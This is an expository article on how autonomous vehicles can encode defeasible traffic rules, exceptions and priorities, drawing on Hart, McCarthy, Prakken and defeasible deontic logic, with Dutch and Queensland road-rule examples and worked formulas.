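# Defeasible traffic rules for autonomous vehicles and conflicts between duties to passengers and bystanders

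## What makes a traffic rule defeasible, and what a driving agent must decide

A defeasible rule is one whose conclusion holds by default but lapses when an exception or a stronger rule applies. Most traffic rules are defeasible. For example, drivers must stop at a red light unless a police officer waves them through. Human drivers handle such exceptions with little thought, including many that no traffic code lists. An autonomous vehicle can rely only on what its designers built or trained into it, so anyone who builds or judges one must decide how it should recognise an exception, what it should do when two rules conflict, and when, if ever, it may break a rule that does apply. The subject draws on legal philosophy, the logic of reasoning with incomplete information, and vehicle engineering. Its hardest cases are unavoidable collisions in which protecting the passengers endangers bystanders,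 meaning people outside the vehicle.

A more ordinary case raises most of the problem. A car is driving on a two-lane road with a solid centre line, which drivers may not cross. A delivery van has stopped ahead and blocks the lane. Nothing is coming the other way. The car can wait, or it can pass the van by driving partly in the opposite lane.

We can ask three separate questions: does the rule against crossing apply here, would this manoeuvre break it, and should the car comply? People rarely distinguish them because the answers usually agree in everyday driving. Whether the rule applies depends on the law and the circumstances. If the local code exempts drivers who pass a stationary obstruction, for example, the rule does not apply to this car. Whether the manoeuvre breaks the rule depends partly on geometry. If the van's driver has pulled half onto the verge, the car may be able to pass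 with all its wheels on its own side, in which case the rule applies but the car has not broken it. The car needs to decide whether to comply only when the rule applies and passing would break it.

Researchers have classified nearly this same scene in different ways. Prakken (2017), in *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law*, a case study of Dutch law, treats passing a stationary vehicle as illegal but socially acceptable when the law forbids changing lanes and no traffic is approaching. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, a survey of the engineering literature, describe a system by Manas and Paschke that stores the manoeuvre as an exception allowing a driver to cross a solid line with caution to get round a stalled vehicle. Prakken's description implies that the car breaks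 a rule, and perhaps ought to, whereas a car that meets the conditions of the exception breaks no rule.

### Rules, duties and exceptions

The conclusion of a strict rule always follows when its conditions hold. Definitions are usually strict. If something is a motor car, it is a vehicle, and no further fact about the road changes that. The rule "If the centre line is solid, drivers may not cross it" is defeasible, because a further fact, such as an officer beckoning the car across, can mean the conclusion no longer follows. Logicians call this kind of reasoning nonmonotonic because learning more can leave you with fewer conclusions. Defeasible rules can therefore survive exceptions, whereas a universal generalisation can have only counterexamples, as Holton (2010) points out in *The Exception Proves the Rule*.

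The conclusion of a traffic rule is that a driver has some duty or liberty. An obligation requires an action, a prohibition forbids one, and a permission allows one. Prakken observes that ordinary criminal law consists of prohibitions, whereas traffic law mostly states obligations and marks the exceptions as explicit permissions. For example, Dutch drivers must keep as far right as possible, but cyclists may ride two abreast.

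Mixing up these categories causes errors. Prakken recounts how Californian police stopped a Google car that was doing 24 mph in a 35 mph zone with a queue of traffic behind it. Google had capped the car's speed at 25 mph for safety, and the police held that it was breaking the state's rule against impeding traffic. Prakken argues that this rule does not conflict with the speed limit, because the limit prohibits driving faster but does not permit every slower speed. A programmer who encodes the limit as "0 to 35 is permitted" would create a conflict that does not exist in the law.

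An explicit exception is stated in the legal text. For example, Dutch drivers must give way to traffic from the right at junctions, but the next paragraph of the same article requires drivers on unpaved roads to give way to those on paved roads, and everyone to give way to trams. An implicit exception is not stated alongside the rule it defeats. Prakken's main example is Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act, which forbids anyone to endanger or impede traffic. It covers dangerous conduct that no specific rule addresses, and it overrides the specific rules whenever following them would itself cause danger or obstruction. It takes precedence because the Act is a statute, while the detailed traffic rules are lower-ranking regulations. Read literally, Article 5 might even apply to the van case, since a car that waits long enough holds up everybody behind it, though Prakken does not draw that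 conclusion.

Some implicit exceptions are unlisted, meaning that a circumstance should defeat a rule although no written clause provides for it. These exceptions give a programmer the most trouble. In *Are there any Rules?*, Endicott (2001) imagines a driver who goes through a red light while fleeing assassins, making way for an ambulance or rushing a dying passenger to hospital. He doesn't know whether English lawmakers ever provided for such cases, but he argues that the driver can be within the law even if they did not.

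### Where the idea comes from

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought the word "defeasible" into this discussion in a 1949 essay, "The Ascription of Responsibility and Rights". His main example was a contract, which exists when there is an offer, an acceptance and the other usual elements, unless something such as fraud or duress defeats it. Loui (1995), in *Hart's Critics on Defeasible Concepts and Ascriptivism*, calls the essay perhaps the first clear statement of defeasibility. Critics attacked the essay and Hart later disavowed it, but according to Loui, defeasibility was the part the critics liked best.

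The argument that matters most for traffic rules is in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of Hart's 1961 book *The Concept of Law*. Hart was answering people who thought that a rule with an open list of exceptions is not a rule. He replied that "A rule that ends with the word 'unless …' is still a rule." In his example, someone who has promised to visit a friend finds on the day that going would mean neglecting a person who is dangerously ill. Everyone accepts this as a good enough reason not to go, but it does not follow that there was never a rule about keeping promises, or that people are free to decide afresh each time.

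Hart gives two reasons why lawmakers cannot list every exception to a rule in advance. They are ignorant of fact, because they cannot foresee every combination of circumstances. More fundamentally, they are also undecided in their aims. A council that bans vehicles from a park has decided that quiet matters more than access for cars and buses. It has not decided whether quiet matters more than a child's pleasure in an electric toy car, because nobody had thought of toy cars. When one turns up, somebody has to make that choice. Hart objects that fixing the meaning of "vehicle" rigidly in advance settles future cases "in the dark". An engineer who hard-codes a traffic rule does the same. Better sensors help with ignorance of fact but not with undecided aims.

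Hart thought some rules were more open to exceptions than others. Some work well because few circumstances would make anyone want to depart from them. One of his examples is the rule about which side of the road to drive on. The choice of side is arbitrary, but once the law has made it, very little outweighs keeping to it. Traffic law is therefore fairly well suited to rules, but exceptions still arise. In discussing the duty to stop, look and listen, Hart remarks that a driver gives up almost nothing by taking this precaution, unless he is driving a man who is bleeding to death to hospital.

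D'Almeida argues, according to a review of his book *Allowing for Exceptions*, that exceptions differ from a rule's other conditions in the burden of proof. Whoever enforces the rule must show that it applies, but need not also show that every exception is absent. He rejects both Hart's early view and the view that an exception is only one more condition of the rule with "not" in front of it. Similarly, a vehicle must detect the solid line, but no design could make it prove the absence of every police officer, ambulance and fallen tree before it treats the line as binding.

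The same difficulty arises in artificial intelligence, where McCarthy (1980), in *Circumscription*, called it the qualification problem. A program might contain the rule that a person can cross a river by rowing boat. The rule holds only if there are oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other, and someone can always think of another condition to add. McCarthy's remedy, circumscription, lets the program conjecture that the facts it has are all the relevant ones. It can then reach a conclusion and act, or first look for further facts that might change the plan. For the car behind the van, one such fact would be that the van is last in a queue at a red light.

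Passing the van involves both McCarthy's conditions for an action to succeed and Hart's conditions for a norm to hold, since the driver's door might open and the prohibition might have an unwritten exception. Circumscription lets the car avoid checking an endless list of conditions, but it cannot supply an exception missing from the car's knowledge. Prakken similarly says that nonmonotonic techniques in general handle exceptions well once someone has programmed them in, but offer no way to recognise that a new one is needed.

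### Defeated rules and outweighed duties

When an exception defeats a rule, no duty remains. If the code exempts drivers who pass an obstruction, a driver who crosses the line to do so needs no excuse. A duty can also stay in force while another reason outweighs it, and breaching it is then a justified violation. Hart's broken promise could be an example of either. He presents the sick person as an exception to the rule, yet most people would feel that they owed the friend a phone call, which suggests that the duty remained in force.

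Lawyers do not always agree on whether necessity, the doctrine that excuses or permits breaking a rule to prevent a greater harm, creates an exception to the rule or justifies violating it. In Prakken's account of Dutch law, necessity works like an implicit exception because a general principle sets the traffic rule aside when a driver safely runs a red light to get a wounded passenger to hospital. Manas and colleagues describe necessity as a defence that justifies a violation, which implies that a violation took place. But they also describe a log entry recording that a manoeuvre broke a rule and was legally permissible under an emergency exception, which conflates the two ideas.

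This choice determines where a builder puts each reason for departing from a rule in the software. An exception is stored with the rule, and the vehicle checks it when working out its duties. An outweighing reason is considered later, when the vehicle compares its options, perhaps by assigning a penalty to each breach. Two cars could follow the same path round the van, one because it derived a permission and the other because it accepted a breach, and an investigator could tell them apart only from their logs. The second car's breach would need to be justified, and a court may disagree with how the car weighed its options.

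### From sensing to planning

A conventional self-driving system works in stages. Perception turns sensor data into a description of the scene, such as a solid line, a stationary van and an empty lane beyond it. Prediction estimates what other road users will do next, such as whether the van is about to pull away. Planning then chooses the vehicle's path and speed. Manas and colleagues note that designers often split the planner in two, with a behaviour planner that selects a manoeuvre ("change lane to the left") and a motion planner that computes the exact trajectory. Traffic rules can be applied at any of these stages, and an early error carries through to the later ones. Prakken cites a 2014 report that Google's car registered pedestrians as moving, column-shaped blurs of pixels. Such a car could avoid hitting a police officer but miss the officer's signal, and it would then never apply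 its rule about obeying police instructions, however well that rule was encoded.

### Three ways to make the vehicle lawful

Prakken distinguishes three approaches to design. Under regimentation, engineers build the system so that it cannot behave in unwanted ways, and they may verify this before release by checking its behaviour against a formal model of lawful driving. The vehicle itself never reasons about law. Regimentation offers the strongest assurance of the three, a guarantee, but only for situations that the engineers could predict, and Prakken thinks open traffic is too complex for them to predict everything. For example, Manas and colleagues describe a planner by Han and colleagues that disables overtaking whenever it detects a no-passing zone. Without a further provision for obstructions, a planner of this type would stay behind the van until it moved.

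In the reasoning approach, the vehicle has an explicit representation of the law and uses it while driving to work out whether an action is lawful. It can therefore judge combinations of circumstances that nobody tested. Its judgment may be wrong if the encoded rules are incomplete or if perception has misclassified the scene, and Prakken doubts that a vehicle could apply a clause as broad as "causing danger" this way.

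In the training approach, the vehicle learns lawful behaviour from many examples. Prakken quotes Google's monthly report of March 2016, which said the company gave its car general capabilities and then "lots of practice". Training does not aim at a full guarantee, and the evidence for it is empirical, namely that the vehicle behaved lawfully in tests. Examples of human driving will probably teach a car to go round stopped vans, but they will also include drivers who did so illegally, and nothing in the footage marks which manoeuvres were illegal.

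Prakken argues that all three approaches need a formal statement of the law, not only the reasoning approach. Whether a manoeuvre is lawful under Dutch rules depends on which of several rules takes priority, so engineers cannot match each behaviour to one article of the code. A trained system also needs a standard to be tested against. Prakken cites a warning from the legal scholars Leenes and Lucivero that the "play book" of scenarios commonly used to test vehicles contains an implicit model of traffic law. Because nobody has written that model down, its errors are hard to find. Builders can also combine the approaches, for example by running a trained planner under a monitor that rejects plans that break encoded rules.

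Prakken thinks an autonomous vehicle's behaviour should be rule-guided rather than rule-governed. A rule-governed vehicle would do whatever the traffic rules require and nothing they forbid. A rule-guided vehicle would also consider social conventions, the purpose of the trip and common sense, which sometimes outweigh the legal rules. His examples are the stationary vehicle and a car that slightly exceeds the speed limit because the whole queue around it does.

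These breaches are very small, and Prakken's account helps explain why. He holds that legal and ethical requirements in traffic almost completely coincide, because traffic ethics has to start from the same values that traffic law promotes, safety and efficiency. He also argues that ethical reasons for overriding a legal rule in many cases fall under a general exception already in the law, such as necessity. A car rushing someone to hospital therefore doesn't need to be rule-guided, as long as it applies the law and its exceptions correctly. This leaves guidance to settle mostly questions of convenience and traffic flow, where the case for breaking the law is weakest. A manufacturer that programs cars to go slightly over the speed limit also adopts that breach as policy for every car it sells, whereas a human driver who does the same decides only for one occasion. Manas and colleagues regard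 the tension between lawful and natural driving as unresolved. Prakken adds that even a rule-guided vehicle needs a specification of what the law requires, because without one its software cannot distinguish a breach from an exception.

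## Writing traffic rules with exceptions and priorities

Before a vehicle can have a specification of the law, someone has to turn the traffic code into rules that a program can apply. *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, 2022) collects several attempts at this. In one, Bhuiyan and colleagues encode the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia, by hand in four steps. Rule 140, which is short enough to illustrate all four steps, prohibits drivers from overtaking a vehicle unless they have a clear view of approaching traffic and can overtake safely.

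The encoder first names the atoms, which are simple statements that are true or false of a scene. Rule 140 has three: the driver overtakes the vehicle, the driver has a clear view of approaching traffic, and the driver can safely overtake. Next, the encoder looks for norms. "Must not" signals a prohibition, and here "unless" introduces a permission. A sentence that only explains what a school zone is contains no norm, so it becomes a definition. The encoder then sorts the atoms into conditions and conclusions. The prohibition on overtaking has no conditions, so it holds by default. The permission to overtake has two conditions, that the driver has a clear view and can overtake safely. Finally, the encoder writes both as rules in a formal logic and records that the permission takes priority over the prohibition.

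None of this is hard for rule 140, but mistakes are easy to make. Rule 141 forbids overtaking on the left, with several exceptions. One covers a stationary vehicle that the driver can safely pass on that side. Bhuiyan and colleagues encoded this exception with the condition that the driver can pass safely *in a marked lane*, but those last words belong to a different exception in the same rule. On a road without marked lanes, their encoding would forbid a car from passing the stationary vehicle on the left, although the law allows it.

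### The notation

Defeasible deontic logic is a formal system for deriving obligations, prohibitions and permissions from defeasible rules. It builds on plain defeasible logic, which Maher, in *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity*, describes as having five ingredients:

- Facts are statements that the program takes as given, such as *Motorbike* for "this is a motorbike".
- Strict rules have a plain arrow: $\textit{Motorbike} \rightarrow \textit{Vehicle}$.
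- Defeasible rules have a double arrow ($\Rightarrow$).
- A defeater, written with a wavy arrow ($\leadsto$), can block a conclusion but cannot establish one.
- The superiority relation is a list of pairs such as $r_2 > r_1$, meaning that $r_2$ wins if the two rules conflict.

The superiority relation must not contain cycles. It affects the outcome only when two rules have exactly opposite conclusions, so ranking a parking rule above a speed limit changes nothing.

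Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, add the deontic part by marking each defeasible rule as creating either an obligation ($\Rightarrow_O$) or a permission ($\Rightarrow_P$). A prohibition is an obligation not to do something, so rule 140 begins as $\Rightarrow_O \neg\textit{Overtake}$, where $\neg$ means "not". An obligation does not imply that anyone fulfils it, so the logic can hold both that a car must not overtake and that it is overtaking, which is a violation.

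Choosing the wrong arrow for an exception can turn a permission into an obligation. Governatori and colleagues give the example of a norm that prohibits U-turns at traffic lights unless there is a sign saying "U-turn permitted". If an encoder writes the exception as an obligation rule and ranks it above the prohibition, the encoded rules require every driver who reaches the sign to make a U-turn. A permission rule only lifts the prohibition, and a defeater would have nearly the same effect.

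The logic also includes a weaker kind of permission. An act is strongly permitted when a rule expressly allows it, and weakly permitted when the logic does not derive a prohibition. Most of what drivers do, such as choosing a route, is only weakly permitted.

### When a conclusion holds

Governatori and Mullins, in *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*, put the test for a conclusion in plain words. There has to be an applicable rule that supports it. In addition, every rule for the opposite conclusion must either be inapplicable or be weaker than some applicable rule on the supporting side. For an obligation to do $q$, a slightly simplified version of Governatori and colleagues' definition reads:

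$$+\partial_O\, q \ \text{ if } \ \exists r \in R^O[q] \text{ applicable, and } \forall s \in R[\sim q]:\ s \text{ is discarded, or } \exists t \in R[q] \text{ applicable with } t > s$$

$+\partial_O\, q$ means that the logic can prove $q$ obligatory, and $\sim q$ is the opposite of $q$. $R^O[q]$ is the set of obligation rules with conclusion $q$. $R[\sim q]$ is the set of all rules with conclusion $\sim q$, including permissions and defeaters. If $s$ is a permission or a defeater, only an obligation rule can serve as $t$. The full definition also covers obligations that are already among the facts.

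The logic discards a rule when any of its conditions fails. An ordinary condition fails when it is not among the facts, so missing information is treated as false. The car therefore does not have to prove that no police officer is present, but an officer whom the cameras miss has no effect on the result.

The rule $t$ that overcomes an objection need not be the rule $r$ that supports the conclusion. Maher describes rules with the same conclusion as working in teams. If one rule for keeping right is too weak to overcome an objection, another can overcome it, and the conclusion stands.

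### Keeping right on a Dutch road

*Road Traffic Signs and Regulations in the Netherlands* (2024), the Dutch government's official English translation of the rules, requires drivers to keep as far to the right as possible (Article 3). However, they need not keep to the right-hand lane when traffic is queuing and the carriageway has several lanes in the same direction (Article 13). According to Prakken, who uses these rules as an example, Article 82 requires road users to follow the instructions of authorised officials, and Article 84 ranks those instructions above traffic signs and rules.

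Even this example requires the encoder to interpret the rules. Prakken writes the condition of Article 13 as a traffic jam on a motorway, but the official wording covers a queue on any carriageway with several lanes in one direction. His version would require a car queuing on a four-lane city street to stay in the right-hand lane, which the official wording does not. The rules below follow the official wording. The phrase "as far to the right as possible" also needs interpretation. In a set of questions and answers about the regulations, the Dutch highways agency Rijkswaterstaat considers a main carriageway with parallel roads beside it. Read literally, Article 3 would send all the traffic onto the parallel road on the right. The agency replies that many exceptions to the basic rule are conceivable. For this example, keeping right means staying in the right-hand lane.

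| Rule | Formal statement | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| $r_3$ | $\textit{Road} \Rightarrow_O \textit{Right}$ | On a public road, keep to the right-hand lane (Article 3) |
| $r_{13}$ | $\textit{Queue}, \textit{Lanes} \Rightarrow_P \neg\textit{Right}$ | In a queue on a multi-lane carriageway, you may leave it (Article 13) |
| $r_{82L}$ | $\textit{OrderLeft} \Rightarrow_O \neg\textit{Right}$ | If an officer orders you out of the lane, leave it (Article 82) |
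| $r_{82R}$ | $\textit{OrderRight} \Rightarrow_O \textit{Right}$ | If an officer orders you to stay in the lane, stay (Article 82) |

Article 82 is written as two rules, $r_{82L}$ and $r_{82R}$, because an officer can give either of two orders, and each conflicts with a different rule. The superiority relation has three pairs. Article 13 is a specific exception to Article 3, so $r_{13} > r_3$. The other two pairs, $r_{82L} > r_3$ and $r_{82R} > r_{13}$, come from Article 84.

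Suppose the car is on a motorway in flowing traffic, so that the facts are *Road* and *Lanes*. Rule $r_3$ applies and supports keeping right. Of the two rules with the opposite conclusion, $r_{13}$ does not apply because there is no queue, and $r_{82L}$ does not apply because there is no order. No applicable rule opposes $r_3$, so the car must keep right.

Now the traffic backs up, which adds *Queue* to the facts. Rule $r_3$ still applies, but so does $r_{13}$, and no applicable rule for keeping right outranks it, so the obligation to keep right no longer holds. The logic can also derive an express permission to leave the lane, because $r_{13}$ applies and the only applicable obligation against it, $r_3$, is weaker. Staying in the right-hand lane remains weakly permitted, since nothing forbids it, so the car may either stay in that lane or leave it.

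A police officer then signals the car to stay where it is, which adds *OrderRight*. Rule $r_{13}$ still opposes keeping right, but $r_{82R}$ applies and outranks it, so the obligation to keep right returns. Rule $r_3$ could not have restored the obligation alone, because $r_{13}$ defeats it. The car also loses its express permission to leave the lane, since $r_{13}$ does not outrank the officer's order. Over the three scenes, the car lost the obligation and regained it, even though it only gained information.

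### Where priorities come from

Prakken finds four sources for the superiority relation in Dutch law, so the encoder should not have to invent it. The example above uses two of these sources.

A specific rule defeats a general one, a principle lawyers call *lex specialis*. The principle is easy to apply to the Dutch regulations because their drafters deliberately separated general rules from exceptions. Article 15, on giving way to the right, is one example.

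Explicit ranking clauses settle many other conflicts. Besides Article 84, Prakken lists clauses that rank traffic signs above general rules, temporary signs above permanent ones, and traffic lights above signs about giving way. Another clause says that when several speed limits conflict, the lowest is valid. This clause is hard to write as a list of ranked pairs, because the ranking depends on the value of each limit. A car that keeps to the lowest limit complies with all of them.

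A higher law also overrides a lower one (*lex superior*), so the Road Traffic Act's ban on causing danger takes priority over the detailed regulations. This principle can conflict with the one that favors the more specific rule (*lex specialis*). The ban is far less specific than a rule about lanes, so a program that set priorities by specificity alone would wrongly rank the lane rule first.

Some priorities exist only because a court decided them. Article 54 requires drivers who carry out special manoeuvres, such as reversing, turning or changing lanes, to give way to all other traffic. This can conflict with the ordinary priority rules, and the traffic code has no clause ranking them. In 2002, the Dutch Supreme Court held that Article 54 overrides those rules. Before that decision, an encoder would have had to guess which rule took priority. A new judgment can also change the superiority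 relation without any amendment to the traffic code.

### Conflicts that no priority settles

Encoders may forget a priority, so it matters what the logic does without it. If the pair $r_{82R} > r_{13}$ is deleted from the last scene above, with the queue and the officer's order to stay right, rule $r_{13}$ still opposes the obligation to keep right and nothing outranks it, so the logic cannot derive the obligation. It cannot derive the express permission to leave the lane either, because the officer's order opposes that permission and $r_{13}$ does not outrank the order. But leaving the lane is weakly permitted, because the obligation to keep right cannot be proved. The car may therefore disregard the officer, and the verdict alone does not show that a priority is missing.

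Governatori and Mullins conclude that when one norm requires an act, another forbids it, and neither ranks higher, both the act and its omission are permitted. They reject the view that neither is permitted, because everything the person could do would then be illegal. They also reject leaving the question open, since a judge has to decide the case and other rules may depend on whether the act was permitted.

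That is reasonable for a judge, who knows there is a conflict, but a car that receives only the verdict "permitted" has no information about the conflict. Its designers can fix this by using the derivation, which shows why the logic found no obligation. Either no rule supports one, or an applicable rule was blocked by an opposing rule that nothing outranked. A car could treat the second case as a fault and fall back on cautious behaviour. Better still, engineers can search for such cases before release by listing every pair of opposing rules that could apply together and checking that the superiority relation covers it. Prakken suggests using a formal specification to test the traffic regulations themselves in this way.

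Such a search will miss conflicts between rules that are not formally opposites. In Prakken's example, a police officer orders a car to stop at a junction, although Article 14 forbids drivers to block junctions. Article 84 gives the officer's order priority. But *Stop* and *¬Block* are unrelated statements in the logic, so it derives both a duty to stop and a duty not to block the junction, without applying the superiority relation. The encoder has to add that stopping there means blocking the junction. Governatori and Mullins propose a general, defeasible rule that if an act is obligatory, then by default so is whatever it implies. The duty to stop then yields a duty to block the junction, which directly conflicts with Article 14, and the encoder can rank the two.

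They do not think every indirect conflict should cancel a duty. In a 1990 shipping case, a company planned to perform two contracts with two ships, and one sank. Both obligations survived the sinking, and although the company could no longer perform both, the court held it in breach of the contract it dropped. The driver at the junction is better off than the company because Article 84 removes one of the duties.

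### Exception clauses instead of priorities

The same rules can do without a superiority relation if each one names its own exceptions. Prakken calls the conversion compilation. For the Dutch example, it gives:

- If the car is on a public road and there is no exception to Article 3, it must keep right.
- There is an exception to Article 3 if traffic is queuing on a multi-lane carriageway, or if an officer orders the car out of the right-hand lane.
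- If traffic is queuing on a multi-lane carriageway and there is no exception to Article 13, the car need not keep right.
- There is an exception to Article 13 if an officer orders the car to stay in the right-hand lane.

Article 82 stays as it was. Each list of exceptions must also be complete, so "there is an exception if" becomes "there is an exception if and only if". Otherwise the program could never derive that there is no exception.

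The conversion is easy to get wrong by hand, and Prakken's own illustration contains a mistake. His exception to Article 13 applies when an officer orders the car *out of* the right-hand lane, but Article 13 already lets the car leave that lane. An order to stay would conflict with it. If an officer in a traffic jam tells a car to keep right, Prakken's compiled rules imply both that it must keep right (Article 82) and that it need not (Article 13), which is the kind of conflict compilation was supposed to remove. This mistake would have been harder to make in the priority version, where one only has to state that Article 82 outranks Article 13.

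Priorities are also easier to maintain. Suppose the legislature requires drivers in a queue to leave a gap for ambulances. In the priority version, the encoder adds a rule and ranks it against the rules it conflicts with, leaving the old rules untouched. In the compiled version, the encoder has to find every rule the new one can defeat and edit each one's list of exceptions.

Exception clauses are better than priorities for an auditor who wants to know which law a particular behaviour is based on. Prakken imagines a designer who wants the car to pick the fastest-moving lane in a jam. With exception clauses, the designer can link this policy to Article 13 and its list of exceptions, so an auditor can check it in one place, which isn't possible with priorities.

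Prakken therefore suggests that engineers write and maintain the version with priorities, which mirrors the structure of the law, and that a program compile it into exception clauses. Delgrande and Schaub translated a related logic with priorities into one without them, which he cites as evidence that this is feasible. Automatic compilation would also have avoided the mistake over Article 13.

Using both forms for the same exception makes the rules harder to amend. In *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) asked language models to encode an Australian telecommunications code. One clause forbids suppliers from closing a customer's complaint, with four exceptions. A model wrote the four exceptions as permissions and also added the absence of all four as a condition of the prohibition. Horner and colleagues marked this as an error because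 the permissions already create the exceptions. Amending any exception would now require two edits, and making only one would leave the rules inconsistent.

### Duties after a breach

Some duties, which logicians call contrary-to-duty obligations, arise only when someone has broken another duty. For example, if a car breaches Article 14 by entering a junction with no room on the far side and blocking it, the car then ought to clear the junction as soon as it can.

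An encoder might try to treat the blockage as an exception, with a rule that the duty not to block lapses once the car is stuck. But then there would be no breach. Governatori and colleagues instead use an operator, $\otimes$, that chains obligations together:

$$\textit{Junction} \Rightarrow_O \neg\textit{Block} \otimes \textit{Clear}$$

A car must not block a junction, and if it does, it must clear the junction. The logic derives the second obligation only when it has derived the first and the facts show that the car has breached it. The first obligation stays in force throughout, so the logic identifies both the breach and what the car should do next.

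The chain counts fulfilling a fallback duty as compliance, which suits contracts better than traffic. In one of Governatori and colleagues' examples, a customer must pay an invoice within seven days, or failing that pay 5% interest, or failing that 10%. A customer who pays late with 10% interest has complied to a lower degree if these duties form one chain, but has broken two rules if they are separate. A supplier may well accept late payment plus interest, but a driver who blocks a junction and then moves off has still committed the offence. It is therefore safer to write a vehicle's duties as separate rules, or at least to log every duty in the chain that the vehicle breaks.

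Not every duty that follows an accident is contrary-to-duty. Article 7 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act forbids people involved in an accident to leave until others can identify them and their vehicle and it is clear that nobody injured is left there in need of treatment. In the translation by the Government of the Netherlands, Article 7 applies to anyone involved in an accident of any kind, so the duty to stay should be an ordinary rule with the accident as its condition. If the duty depended on a breach of Article 6, which bans causing injury, a car that somebody else had run into would be free to drive away.

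### Rules about time

Many engineers encode traffic rules in temporal logic instead, which describes how a situation may develop from moment to moment. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) cites an encoding of part of the German road code in linear temporal logic alongside the Queensland work in defeasible deontic logic. In linear temporal logic, $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment", and $a\,\mathbf{W}\,b$ means that $a$ stays true at least until $b$ becomes true. The Dutch rule that drivers approaching a level crossing must wait until it is completely free becomes:

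$$\mathbf{G}\,(\textit{Approach} \rightarrow (\neg\textit{Enter}\ \mathbf{W}\ \textit{Free}))$$

An engineer can turn such a formula into a monitor, a small program that tracks a drive and reports when the car breaks the rule. Metric temporal logic adds durations, so a rule can require something to happen within three seconds.

Exceptions are more awkward to write. Suppose one formula forbids the car from ever going on red and another requires it to go whenever an officer waves it on. If an officer waves the car through a red light, no behaviour satisfies both. In the same workshop volume, Westhofen and colleagues, who encoded German motorway rules, explain that two rules will contradict each other if their conditions can hold together but their conclusions cannot, unless something ranks the rules. Standard temporal logic has no ranking, so the encoder must compile the exception by hand,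 adding "and no officer is waving" to the condition of the red-light formula.

Westhofen and colleagues encountered the problem in the German rule on following distance, which requires that the gap *generally* be large enough to stop if the vehicle in front brakes suddenly. They represented "generally" by an atom that is false in exceptional situations, such as driving in a convoy or moving off after waiting in traffic. Because they could not list all the exceptions, they needed two versions of this atom, one for proving that a car had complied and another for proving that it had not. In some cases, the encoding can prove neither.

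How much a vehicle needs temporal logic depends on the rules. Prakken sees no need for a systematic treatment of time in Dutch traffic law, and for many rules he is right. At a level crossing, a car that recomputes its duties several times a second needs only the rule that it must not enter while the crossing is occupied, not a temporal formula. But Dutch drivers must also give *advance* warning of a turn, and a snapshot of a turning car doesn't show whether it signalled beforehand. The program needs some record of the past, either in the logic or in a fact such as "has been signalling for three seconds" that another component supplies.

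Some researchers have combined the approaches. Prakken cites a temporal defeasible logic by Governatori, Rotolo and Rubino, and Westhofen and colleagues cite a thesis by Esterle that uses defeasible rules within linear temporal logic. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) combines obligations with branching time, in which each moment has several possible futures. Branching time suits traffic because the car controls its own choices but not those of other drivers. The paper uses the logic to formalise part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules from Intel that would prevent all accidents if every car followed them.

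### What encoding costs

Applying the rules takes little computation. Maher proves that a program can compute every conclusion of a propositional defeasible theory (one without variables) in time proportional to the theory's size. Governatori and colleagues prove the same for the version with obligations, permissions and chains. Their algorithm repeatedly takes a statement whose status it has settled and deletes it from the rules. It can delete each occurrence only once, so the size of the rule set limits the total work. Most other logics with exceptions are much harder to compute. For example, every known general method for circumscription, McCarthy's remedy for the qualification problem, can take exponential time in the worst case.

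The guarantee does not extend to rules with variables. *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* (2020) presents a defeasible logic for large rule sets and finds that the computation required is linear without variables but exponential for arbitrary theories. Traffic rules use variables such as "a vehicle" and "another vehicle", so the program has to copy the rule for each combination in the scene. With 30 vehicles in view, it has to check the German distance rule for 870 ordered pairs. If a car judges only its own driving, it can treat itself as the following vehicle in every pair, which leaves 29. Most traffic rules involve only one or two road users, so the number of copies should stay manageable.

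Human labour is the main cost of encoding traffic law. Horner and colleagues report that an experienced coder manages only four or five pages of law a day, with serious concerns about burnout. Prakken points out that Dutch traffic law is modest in size and changes little, which limits the work. Still, Westhofen and colleagues identified more than 160 German rules relevant to motorway driving alone, and needed more than 600 terms to express them.

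Language models can produce a first draft of the formal rules. Horner and colleagues tested several 2025 models, since superseded, on 22 passages of the telecommunications code. The best runs reproduced 69% of the rules in an expert's encoding with both the conditions and the conclusion correct. In this comparison, the models never substituted an obligation for a permission or the reverse, but their rules often had too many or too few conditions. Some of the apparent errors were legitimate rules that the expert had left out.

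Human encodings are themselves an unreliable standard. Horner and colleagues describe an experiment in which three experienced coders independently encoded the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act. No rules matched exactly, and only about 3% matched in meaning. After the coders agreed on a shared vocabulary and tried again, between 26% and 53% matched in meaning. Much of the disagreement had evidently come from the choice of atoms, so manufacturers who want their cars to apply the law consistently would benefit from agreeing on atoms first. Even with shared atoms, the coders disagreed about roughly half the rules or more. Differently written rules can still lead to the same verdict on the road, but this has to be tested on actual scenes.

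## Turning vague legal terms into measurable facts and checking the result

A car can apply an encoded rule only if it can work out whether each atom is true of the scene. It can usually tell from a camera image whether "the centre line is solid" is true. "The driver can safely overtake" is harder, because no sensor detects safety. Terms like "safely" have open texture, meaning that nobody has settled in advance how they apply to new cases. Someone has to replace them with quantities the car can measure and pick a threshold.

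### From a phrase to a number

Imagine a car at 90 km/h behind a lorry at 70 km/h on a two-lane road. To pull out 20 metres behind the lorry and pull in 20 metres ahead of it, the car has to gain about 60 metres, counting the lengths of both vehicles. At a speed difference of 20 km/h, this takes nearly 11 seconds. The car travels 270 metres in that time, and so does an oncoming car at 90 km/h, so the manoeuvre needs at least 540 metres of clear road. In general:

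$$D = (v + v_o)\,\frac{g}{v - v_l} + m$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_l$ the lorry's speed, $v_o$ the speed of oncoming traffic, $g$ the distance to gain and $m$ a safety margin. The formula replaces "safe to overtake" with "the road is clear for at least $D$ metres". It is ordinary physics, but the designer chooses the gaps within $g$, the margin and the assumed speed of oncoming traffic. If the designer allows for oncoming cars at 120 km/h, the car needs 630 metres of clear road instead of 540 and will overtake less often.

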